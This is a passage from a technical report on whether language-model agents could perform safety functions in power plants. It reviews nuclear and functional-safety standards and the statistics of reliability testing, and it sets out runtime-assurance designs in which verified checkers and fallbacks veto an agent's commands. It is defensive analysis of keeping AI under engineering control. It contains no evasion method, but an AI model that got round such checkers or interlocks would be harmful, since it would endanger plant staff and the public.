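A more accurate model would behave more predictably and might contain fewer faults, but it would be no easier to specify or review. An assessor applying these criteria would have good reason to reject a language model for a SIL 2 function even if it passed every test. At SIL 1, the row on AI is no obstacle, but the other requirements still apply.

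The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, says the row is under review for future editions, so it may not stay in the standard. An annex to the report assesses each technique in IEC 61508-3 and finds that most also suit AI systems. But formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application, and coding standards, which work for the software that runs a model, are very difficult to apply to the model itself.

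### Nuclear categories and software

Nuclear standards use categories instead of SILs. IEC 61226 assigns each function to a category according to its role in safety. Category A functions, such as reactor shutdown and emergency cooling, have the principal role in preventing serious accidents. Category B functions complement them, for example by keeping the plant within limits so that it doesn't need to shut down. Category C functions have an indirect or auxiliary role, and functions with no role in safety have no category. IEC 61513 adapts the approach of IEC 61508 to nuclear plants and sets requirements for the systems that carry out these functions.

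Software for category A functions must meet IEC 60880. Its developers must work from a complete specification, keep the design simple, leave out features the task doesn't need, and have an independent team verify each stage. A language model cannot satisfy these rules, however accurate it is. A general-purpose model can also write sonnets and summarise court cases, and nobody can remove those abilities or show which parameters implement which requirement. IEC 62138 sets less strict rules for category B and C software, and a language model that only displays information would be more likely to meet them.

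US regulations require many reactors to meet the 1991 edition of another standard, IEEE 603. Its single-failure criterion requires the protection system to work despite any one failure inside it. Designers often meet this criterion with four channels, each with its own sensors and electronics, and the system shuts the reactor down if any two detect that a limit has been crossed. IEEE 603 also requires the channels to be independent of one another and of the ordinary control system, so an agent in the control system could fail completely without affecting the shutdown. Once a protective action starts, it must run to completion, so an agent could not stop it partway.

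IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds rules for computers in safety systems, and predictable timing is a central concern. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) mandatory response times as an example of the consistency that safety engineers require. Timing alone would not exclude a language model, because a forward pass involves a fixed computation and engineers can calculate its maximum duration on dedicated hardware. But they would have to strictly limit the number of tokens, which would prevent the model from reasoning at length about a difficult case.

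### Failures that redundancy does not prevent

Four channels protect very well against a broken sensor but not against an error they all share, known as a common-cause failure. Four copies of one language model would be an extreme case of this risk. The NRC requires designers of digital protection systems to analyse what would happen if a shared software defect disabled the system during an accident. If the consequences are unacceptable, the designers must provide a different means of protection, such as simple analog equipment or a manual action that operators have enough time to take.

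In principle, this allows a language model in a protection system with a diverse backup. But the backup would have to handle the accident alone, so the designer would need to explain what the model added.

Britain also limits the reliability that a company may claim. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) normally accepts no figure better than one common-cause failure in 100,000 demands, even for a simple redundant system. ONR and regulators in several other countries treat with extreme caution any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. In IEC 61508 terms, that keeps software out of SIL 4. If a potential accident is serious enough to require stronger protection, the designers must add a second system of a different kind. The designers of the British EPR, a large pressurised-water reactor, added a backup without computers.

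The ONR wants two separate arguments for the software itself. The developers have to show that they followed excellent practice from specification to commissioning, and an independent team has to examine and test the finished product. A language model might do well in the independent team's tests, but it would fail the first argument for the same reasons that it fails IEC 60880.

Even if a language model made no mistakes in ten million simulated emergencies, a company could not expect the ONR to accept a claim of one failure in a million demands. The British limit reflects doubt about shared faults and untested conditions as well as the number of tests.

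### Operators' licences and isolated networks

In the United States, 10 CFR 50.54 allows only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls, which the NRC defines as equipment that directly affects the reactor's reactivity or power. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the plant is running, and nobody may use other equipment that could affect the power without that operator's knowledge and consent. Only a person can obtain a licence, because applicants must pass a medical examination.

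An agent therefore cannot replace a licensed operator under this rule, however well it performs. But the rule has never prevented automatic control. Many pressurised-water reactors can move their control rods automatically to hold the coolant at a set temperature, while an operator watches and can take over. The operator knows in advance what this controller will do and consents to it by switching it on. An operator cannot consent in the same way to an agent that decides for itself when to change the power, so a company could make only a weak argument that such an agent is just another automatic controller.

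The second rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires companies to protect the digital systems they use for safety, security and emergency response against cyberattack. The NRC's guidance recommends layers of networks in which data can flow out of the most important layers but not into them, though the rule itself does not require isolation. Companies usually enforce the one-way flow with a data diode, a device that physically transmits in only one direction. A language model in an outside data centre could receive instrument readings through the diode but could not send commands back. The company would have to send the model's advice to a person or run the model inside the protected network.

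These requirements apply only to nuclear plants, and they may change because the NRC is rewriting many of its regulations. The United States has no federal licence for operators of gas-fired plants, although staff who run the North American transmission grid in real time must hold a certificate from the reliability organisation NERC.

Office work on nuclear safety equipment has rules too. Appendix B of the NRC's reactor regulations requires quality assurance for design, purchasing and maintenance. It does not forbid companies from using language models for first drafts, but qualified people must still review documents that affect safety.

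These rules bar even a perfectly accurate language model from carrying out a category A function, replacing an American licensed operator, or sending commands into a protected nuclear network from outside. The single-failure criterion, the diversity rules and the timing requirements do not rule it out, because engineers could meet them with extra equipment or a suitable design.

### Standards for AI in safety systems

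Standards bodies have begun to write separate documents for AI. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), offers guidance but no binding requirements. Its classification usefully separates what an AI system does from how well people can check it.

| Usage level | Part played by the AI | Example in a power plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in a safety system | A model decides when to shut the reactor down |
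| A2 | Works in a safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for faults in the protection channels |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety system | A model drafts code for a controller |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An agent chooses set points, which changes how often protection must act |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | An agent searches documents on a separate computer |

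The examples are not in the report. A document search belongs in level D only if its answers do not affect work on safety equipment. If technicians rely on it to decide how to repair a shutdown valve, it belongs in level C.

The second part of the classification sorts technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II requires additional methods, and suitable ones exist. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. The report allows Class III only at level D, so it would exclude even an agent that chooses set points if the agent's model were in Class III.

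It therefore matters which class a language model belongs to. The text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards places deep-learning models in Class II or III, depending on the application. Its example of Class II is a neural network that recognises pedestrians in camera images. Developers can define the network's training data, check how well the data cover different roads and weather, and detect unfamiliar conditions. A small model with a fixed set of plant readings and commands might qualify for Class II in the same way. A general-purpose model would be much harder to justify, because the power company doesn't know everything the model was trained on and can't list every task it might attempt.

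Specialists have not agreed on how to check such systems. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), Ladkin calls it an open question how developers can verify machine learning in safety-critical applications. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, describes a gap between the methods used to build AI and those that safety standards recommend. It proposes filling the gap with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence would cover ten areas, including data, security, human factors and maintenance. British law leaves some room for this, because a company can argue from first principles where no standard exists.

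ISO and IEC are now turning their report into TS 22440, a technical specification with requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's project list, the first part will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI that helps people develop safety functions. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, will contain examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Once the specification is published, plant owners will still have to use it together with existing safety standards.

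Railway engineers are making smaller changes. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to a European standard for railway software. The amendment would state that the standard's ratings of AI mainly cover the design of safety functions and do not strictly apply to development tools. It would also give examples of AI in work that isn't critical to safety.

Development tools may be the easiest way for language models to contribute to safety systems. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, had a language model read a machinery safety standard and help translate it into a formula for a robot that works near people. The robot is safe if the distance to the nearest person is at least

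maximum approach speed × reaction time + braking margin.

Engineers check the formula before use. In operation, an ordinary program applies it and stops the robot if someone comes too close, so a hallucination by the language model cannot affect the robot after the check. A different neural network finds people in the camera images, and its errors could still affect the robot. Huang and colleagues describe their prototype as a path towards compliance, not a certified product. Control engineers could use a language model in the same way to draft the shutdown logic for a pump.

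AI agents still have nothing like a SIL. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) surveys their use in power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing, and communication networks. It finds the same gaps in all four fields: no safety guarantees when conditions change, no standard tests of trustworthiness, too little formal verification and monitoring during operation, and inadequate human oversight. It recommends a shared framework modelled on graded certification in aviation and the car industry.

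### Guidance from regulators and the EU AI Act

The nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and Britain published joint principles for AI in September 2024. They advise developers to start with established nuclear safety and security engineering, and to consider both the consequences of a failure and how autonomous the AI is. An autonomous agent with a minor task may need less scrutiny than an AI that only advises operators but whose mistakes could contribute to an accident. The paper creates no new legal requirements and does not approve any technology.

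In the same year, the NRC published a Southwest Research Institute study of gaps in NRC regulatory guidance. One kind of gap appears where a guide tacitly assumes that a person will carry out an action. If an agent did the work instead, the guide would have no test of the agent's competence. A company that wanted to use an agent would have to negotiate with the regulator case by case, because the guide would neither permit nor ban it.

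In December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance that addresses language models more directly. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, which covers protection but not every use in a plant. The agencies allow other uses with human oversight and a safe way to continue if the AI fails. The advice is not compulsory, and "almost certainly" leaves room for an exception.

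The European Union's AI Act, which will be binding, classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Safety components include those whose failure endangers people or property, so the term could cover an agent that controls the plant as well as one in a protection system. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical records and automatic logs, allow effective human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no numerical failure rate for power plants and does not exclude language models.

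These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Companies still have to follow existing industrial and nuclear safety rules.

### Demands on the five roles

The table below lists the demands on each role and the properties of language models that make those demands hard to meet. The entries on licensed operators, nuclear categories and one-way networks do not apply to gas-fired plants.

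| Role | Main demands | Conflicting properties of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Office and maintenance work | Quality assurance and qualified review of documents that affect safety; no plan may disable redundant equipment without other protection | Convincing false details, such as valve numbers, that reviewers can miss |
| Advice to operators | A person decides; some displays belong to a nuclear safety category | Stated confidence that may not distinguish wrong diagnoses from right ones; sensitivity to wording |
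| Supervisory control | Independent protection; no assumed rate below one dangerous failure in about 11 years without building to IEC 61508; a licensed operator's consent to changes in reactor power | Unforeseen decisions that trigger protection more often; updates that require testing the whole model again |
| Direct control | A response within a fixed time; a licensed operator at the reactor controls; no commands from outside a protected nuclear network | Reasoning of variable length; different actions in nearly identical situations; dependence on outside data centres unless the company runs the model itself |
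| Protection system | A SIL or category A; complete specification and verification; protection against single and common-cause failures | Parameters that nobody can trace to a specification; identical errors in every copy |

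## Can testing show that an agent is reliable enough?

A company that wants an agent to perform a safety function has to show that the agent fails rarely enough, say in fewer than one emergency in 10,000. The most direct way is to test it in many simulated emergencies and count the failures. For the strictest limits, this takes so many tests that researchers decades ago judged it infeasible for ordinary software. For more modest limits, the number of tests is manageable, and the hard part is making them realistic.

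### How many tests it takes

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on a demand. If the tests are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails once in 100 demands has a 90 percent chance of passing ten tests in a row, so ten successes prove little. Its chance of passing 300 in a row is about 5 percent, so after 300 successes engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below 0.01.

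To find the number for any other limit, they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The same rule applies to failures per hour, with hours of operation in place of tests.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Testing without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure in 100 demands | 300 demands |
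| Fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| Fewer than one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

Showing with 99 percent confidence that an agent's failure rate is below p takes about 4.6/p tests without a failure. If the agent fails once, 95 percent confidence takes about 4.7/p tests in total. If engineers correct the fault, they have a new system and, strictly speaking, must restart the count from zero.

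Benchmarks for agents support much weaker claims. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, even a perfect record on the 825 general runs would have supported only the claim that an agent's failure rate was below 0.36 percent. For the 130 airline runs, the limit would have been 2.3 percent. Both limits are too low, because each task was run five times. If the five attempts always had the same outcome, the repeats would add no information, and the limits would rise to 1.8 percent and 11 percent.

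### Why the problem is older than language models

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) did similar calculations for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program's failures look random because its inputs arrive unpredictably. For a program that is allowed to fail in only one ten-hour flight in a billion, they calculated that testers would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure with one machine, and 114 years with 10,000 machines.

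Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to correct faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft limit after 23 corrections, but at ten inputs a second, finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years. Extrapolating the falling error rates of language models to the level a safety function requires has the same problem, because nobody can check that the trend continues that far.

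The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a million, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing cannot rule out rare joint failures. If they occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

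Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by a Bayesian method, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, they give the probability that it will run for another t hours as

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

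After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a one-in-1,000 chance of lasting another million. An observer who believes after such a short test that the program will last the million hours must have believed it almost as strongly before the test.

They considered whether a developer's good record could justify such a belief. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 92 percent, so the new program still has a one in 12 chance of missing its reliability target. Repairing faults doesn't show that a program is reliable enough either, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and the remaining faults may cause errors extremely rarely. In some large systems, about a third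 of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Very reliable software can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in 1990. They argue that nobody could have known the switches were this reliable before many of them had been in use for a long time.

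Regulators have nevertheless approved software without such proof. The British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, though one of its officials, quoted in *Design for Validation*, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Guidance for airliner software set no numerical limit on errors because its writers did not trust the available methods of estimating them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

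Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they set one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands as the best reliability anyone can claim for software, and they call it absurd to apply one limit to every system. Later writers often read the 1993 papers that way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

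Tests cannot show, before a conventional program enters service, that it fails less than once in a billion hours. It would therefore be unfair to reject an agent only because tests cannot show this about the agent. The better objection is that engineers have other evidence about conventional programs.

### What engineers can examine besides test results

Suppose a program must close a fuel valve when two of three sensors show a pressure above 80 bar. Reviewers can compare the code with this requirement line by line. They can use static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, to look for errors such as division by zero. They may also be able to prove mathematically that the program sends the closing command for every combination of readings that meets the condition, including combinations that no tester would try.

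A proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, so it does not rule out failures caused by faulty sensors or by a pressure limit that should have been 70 bar. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini also found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices reduce failures. They called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what reliability a developer may claim after following its rules for a given SIL.

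There is much less to examine in a language model, because nobody can trace its parameters to a rule like the one about 80 bar. Researchers have proved safety properties of small neural networks, such as experimental ones for avoiding aircraft collisions. These networks have a few numerical inputs and a few hundred neurons, and a property such as "never advise a left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left" is easy to define. Nobody can even write a complete mathematical definition of safe advice for a general language model.

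Pan and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can be unsound, or can misrepresent the process that produced the answer, even when the answer is correct. Reading it is therefore no substitute for inspecting code, or for inspecting the explicit rules that older expert systems followed. Tests have to supply almost all the evidence that an agent is reliable, whereas a conventional program can also be judged on other evidence.

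### Why agents are harder to test

The 3/p rule holds only if testers draw their cases in the same proportions as real demands. Suppose 2 percent of a plant's real emergencies involve a combination of faults that the simulator cannot produce, and the agent fails in all of them. Its real probability of failure is then at least 2 percent, even if it passes 30,000 simulated emergencies or 30 million. Tests can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands only if they represent all but a tiny fraction of what could happen. Engineers have few records to compare with the simulator, because serious emergencies are rare.

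An agent that receives only numbers from the plant's computer is easier to test than one that also reads operators' messages. Engineers can vary fifty sensor readings systematically, but it is much harder to generate a realistic mix of the messages that tired operators might type during an alarm. Those messages matter because many models are sensitive to rewording.

Testers also need a reliable way to recognise a failure, which software engineers call a test oracle. For an agent that controls a tank's level, a simple program can check that the level stayed within its range. For an agent that diagnoses faults, someone has to know the right diagnosis and decide whether a partly correct one counts. If the oracle always misses one type of failure, more tests will not reveal it.

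Test results can also become outdated. Pan and colleagues warn that results from one configuration may no longer hold after a change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the documents the agent searches. A plant revises its procedures regularly, so an agent that reads them can behave differently even if the model stays the same. An agent that stores its own experience in memory is especially hard to test, because its probability of failure may drift while it works. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant probability and noted that a varying one would take even more testing.

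### Simulators, prior evidence and frozen models

The number of tests is less of an obstacle than it was in 1993. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. If a program gets one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing could show that it meets their aircraft limit in an expected 16 days. They did not pursue this exception, because flight computers process at least ten inputs a second.

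A protection system seldom has to act, so it resembles their exception. If each simulated emergency lasts ten minutes, 30,000 emergencies take 5,000 hours, or about ten days on 20 simulators. An agent that chooses set points every five minutes makes 3.6 million decisions in 300,000 hours. At ten seconds per decision, 100 copies of the agent, each with its own simulator, could make that many in about four days.

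Testing against even the strictest limit might be affordable in principle. Three billion hours contain 36 billion such decisions. If each took 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost one dollar, the tokens would cost $36 million, and the simulation would cost extra. But the result would support a claim of one failure in a billion hours only if the simulator were accurate enough, and no amount of computing can establish that accuracy. As Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011, cheap simulation shifts the doubt from the number of tests to the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether each test passed.

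Engineers can also use a Bayesian calculation to combine test results with what they already know. The calculation requires a prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, and an assessor can seldom justify so much detail. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) develop a method in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports, then derives the least favourable prior consistent with it.

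For example, suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a system fails in no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to be 95 percent sure that it fails in no more than one in 10,000. In the worst case, a good system is only just that good, and a bad one is only just over the limit, where tests are least likely to expose it. After n tests without a failure, the confidence is at least

0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

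With prior evidence, an assessor can reach 95 percent confidence after about 8,300 tests instead of 30,000. If the assessor is only 50 percent sure at the start, it takes about 32,700, so the prior evidence doesn't reduce the number of tests.

Salako and Muhammad list successful use elsewhere, thorough analysis of the code and the quality of the development process as possible grounds for such a belief. A language model can offer the first, but office work is poor evidence of how it would run a reactor, so the method helps little in judging an agent for that job. The method also assumes that tests are independent, and earlier work found that small departures from this assumption can change the result significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may be correlated.

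That paper also describes using evidence that a system is no more likely to fail in a new situation than in an old one. A company might make this argument for an updated model, but it would have to show that the model is no worse than its predecessor at the plant's own tasks, because a model can improve on average and still get worse at one of them.

Freezing the agent is simpler and lets the evidence accumulate, but a company can't freeze it if the supplier may replace the model at any time. After a necessary change, the company can repeat the simulator tests within days or weeks, but not ten years of experience in the plant.

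Proof remains useful for small components that work alongside the model. A short program that limits how far an agent may move a valve may be simple enough to verify completely. Littlewood and Strigini recommend expressing such evidence as a probability that the program has no faults. A fault-free program never fails because of its design, however long it runs, so such a claim avoids the rapid growth in testing time.

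### What Waymo could measure and a power plant cannot

Driverless cars are the best example of AI whose evidence of reliability came from use. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that demonstrating their reliability would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, so test-driving before sale could not be enough. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that showing they match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death, a figure that follows from the 3/p rule. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, a researcher who reworked the problem objects that nobody would build such a car without other precautions, and considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

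By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for comparable human drivers. An independent study of about 50 million of its miles found 1.28 crashes per million, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

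Waymo could obtain these strong results because human drivers crash often. After about 800,000 miles with no injury crashes, a fleet could show that its injury crash rate is lower than the human rate. Deaths are so much rarer that 271 million miles would be slightly too few to show the same for them, even if none had occurred.

California still barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three cars had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

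The decision is consistent with the crash figures, because Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways. Good evidence from one environment did not carry over to another, as Littlewood and Strigini had warned. The repairs also fit their argument. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier pause and corrections, but the state found that cars kept entering construction zones afterwards. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, said that Waymo's software has kept changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

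A power company could not gather evidence in the same way. If 400 reactors, roughly the world's total, all used the same agent for protection and each needed one real emergency shutdown a year, it would take 75 years to observe 30,000 demands. Waymo could also learn from minor crashes, whereas a reactor operator cannot accept a series of accidents to measure how often they happen.

Testing is more promising for routine control. The same 400 reactors run for about 3.5 million hours a year, enough to test a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours within about a month if all of them used the same agent. A company could begin without risk to the plant by having the agent recommend set points that nobody applies. Engineers would learn how its choices differ from the operators', but not how the plant would have responded, and they would learn almost nothing about emergencies from a quiet month. There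 are more gas-fired plants, and an accident in one does less harm, so companies could gather experience there sooner, but they would need new evidence before using the agent in a reactor.

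## Can checks around a model make its errors safe?

Tests can show that an agent handles routine control well, but they can hardly show that it would act correctly in a rare emergency. A company may not need to show that if the agent only proposes commands and a short, separate program can refuse them. Engineers can read such a program line by line and may be able to prove that it never accepts a command that breaks a stated limit. If this works, premise 4 of Sikka's argument, that tools and checkers do not repair a model's limits, is false for at least some jobs.

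### A proposer, a checker and a fallback

The best-known version of this design is the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a design for process-control systems that was then about 20 years old. An unverified advanced controller runs the plant efficiently. A baseline controller is less efficient but simple enough to verify. A decision module watches the plant and hands control to the baseline controller when the advanced controller's commands could lead to danger. Engineers certify the decision module (the checker) and the baseline controller (the fallback) before use, but not the advanced controller, which could be a language model.

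Phan, Grosu and colleagues write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that the fallback in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to the advanced controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also describes a version that can do this, which switches back when the system is safe and stable.

Simplex belongs to a wider family of methods called runtime assurance, which check a system while it operates. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled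 up. Its response did not depend on why the pilot's commands were bad, so it would work the same way if a neural network had been flying.

The checker can also intervene less drastically, by blocking or changing a single command while the advanced controller stays in charge. Engineers call this shielding. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose combining shielding with switching, so that the checker changes the command for a small violation and switches to the fallback for a serious one. They describe the whole arrangement as separating capability from authority, because even a very capable model's commands reach the equipment only while the conditions for trusting it hold.

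### One command, step by step

Suppose a tank overflows at 5 metres. With the inlet valve fully open, the water rises 10 centimetres a minute. The valve takes a minute to close, and the water rises another 5 centimetres in that time. The level sensor may be wrong by up to 5 centimetres.

The sensor reads 4.20 metres, and the agent proposes to open the valve fully for five minutes. The checker calculates that this will raise the reading to 4.70 metres. It adds 5 centimetres for closing the valve and 5 for the sensor, gets 4.80, and accepts the command. Five minutes later, the agent proposes another five minutes with the valve open. The same calculation now gives 5.30 metres, so the checker rejects the command and reports how far it exceeds the limit. The agent proposes one minute instead, which gives 4.90, and the checker accepts.

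The checker also reads the level every second, whether or not the agent has proposed anything. If the reading reaches 4.85 metres with the valve open, the fallback closes the valve. The water can then rise no higher than about 4.95 metres.

The checker has to keep the plant in states from which the fallback can still prevent harm, so checking only the overflow limit is not enough. At 4.97 metres with the valve open, the tank has not overflowed, but it will, because nothing can close the valve in time. Hobbs and colleagues give the similar example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

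### How the safety claim moves to the checker

An agent that chooses set points every five minutes makes about 105,000 proposals a year. Suppose the checker and fallback together fail to contain one dangerous proposal in 1,000, so the protection system has to act. Suppose also that the protection system fails one in every 1,000 times it is needed.

| Dangerous proposals by the agent | Demands on the protection system | Accidents |
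|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One in 950 years | One in 950,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in 9.5 years | One in 9,500 years |
| 1 in 10 | About ten a year | One in 95 years |

The middle agent makes about 105 dangerous proposals a year, and without a checker it would cause an accident about once a decade. With a checker, it triggers the protection system about as often as companies must assume an ordinary control system does under IEC 61508. An agent without a checker would match that rate only if fewer than one in a million of its proposals were dangerous.

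The worst agent is still unacceptable for most plants, even though its checker is just as good. The middle agent's checker has to refuse a command about twice a week. If each refusal hands control to the fallback, the plant loses output and its equipment goes through extra changes in temperature and pressure. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

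The checker does not reduce the amount of testing needed, because the dangerous commands used to test it have to resemble the ones the agent will actually produce. By the 3/p rule, an agent without a checker would need about 3 million test decisions to support a claim of one dangerous proposal in a million. With the checker, the company needs 3,000 decisions to show that the agent errs less than once in 1,000, and 3,000 dangerous commands to show that the checker and fallback contain all but one in 1,000. But an agent that errs once in 1,000 decisions takes 3 million decisions to produce those 3,000 commands.

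If engineers can prove that the checker refuses every command that could take the water above 5 metres, the proof covers any command an agent might invent. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't depend on the main controller, so it stays valid when the company replaces the model. This removes much of the difficulty with updates. The proof still depends on how the tank, the valve and the sensor behave.

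### A language model at a simulated reactor

How much a checker has to catch depends on how good the model's proposals are, and researchers have begun to measure their quality. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to move a reactor's control rods. The model, SmolLM2-360M, has 360 million parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. It received the current power and a target power as text, and wrote a position, a time and a speed for each of two banks of rods. KOMODO, a simulator of pressurised-water reactors, then carried out the command and calculated the final power.

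The researchers used the simulator to create training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenarios. In the first stage of training, the model learned what valid rod commands look like, without seeing any power levels. In the second, it learned which commands produce which changes in power. The researchers tested each version of the model in 2,000 new runs. The model succeeded in only 0.3 percent of runs when they skipped the first stage.

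| Training scenarios | Within ±1% of target power | Within ±5% | Within ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

More training data alone cut the mean error from 10.05 percent with the smallest training set to 0.61 percent with the largest.

The main success measure is lenient, however, because it counts a run as a success if the power ends within 5 percent of the target. A model asked to change the power by 4 percent can succeed without moving the rods. Even so, all 53 of the best model's misses came on changes below 10 percent, where it succeeded in 86 percent of runs. By the 3/p rule, 2,000 runs without an error above 10 percent support only the claim that such errors happen in fewer than 0.15 percent of cases.

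Two simple conventional methods did worse, with 40.7 and 75.8 percent of runs within 5 percent of the target. But they too had to set the whole rod movement in advance, whereas a normal controller measures the power as it changes and adjusts the rods. Lee and colleagues do not claim to beat modern control methods. They started every run with the rods in the same position and did not test sensor faults, abnormal conditions or sequences of commands.

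Nothing checked the model's commands before they reached the simulated reactor. A company could add a checker that runs each command in the simulator first, and in this experiment it would have caught all 53 misses. That would prove little, since the checker and the "reactor" would be the same program. In a real plant, the checker's simulator would differ from the reactor, so some bad commands would pass. Lee and colleagues propose their model only as one component alongside monitoring, verification and other layers of protection.

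### Recovering from faults

Vyas, Gill and colleagues at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg tested the full arrangement of proposals, checks and fallback in *From Detection to Action* (2026). They gave language models the job of keeping a process plant running after a fault. Conventional software detects the fault. One language-model agent chooses a safe operating state, and another uses a database of how the plant's parts are connected to choose which valves, pumps or set points to adjust to reach it. A simulation of the plant tests the proposal, and ordinary software checks the result against limits and interlocks (rules that block unsafe operations). If the proposal fails, the agents receive the reason and try again. After a fixed number of attempts, a conventional safety system takes over.

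The researchers tested two small OpenAI models on two simulated plants, with ten runs for each fault. In the first plant, which moves liquid between four tanks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on the first attempt in all 60 runs, including ten without a fault. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51. It never left out a necessary pump or valve, but it sometimes switched on extra ones. For example, it often started the main pump when that pump was failing.

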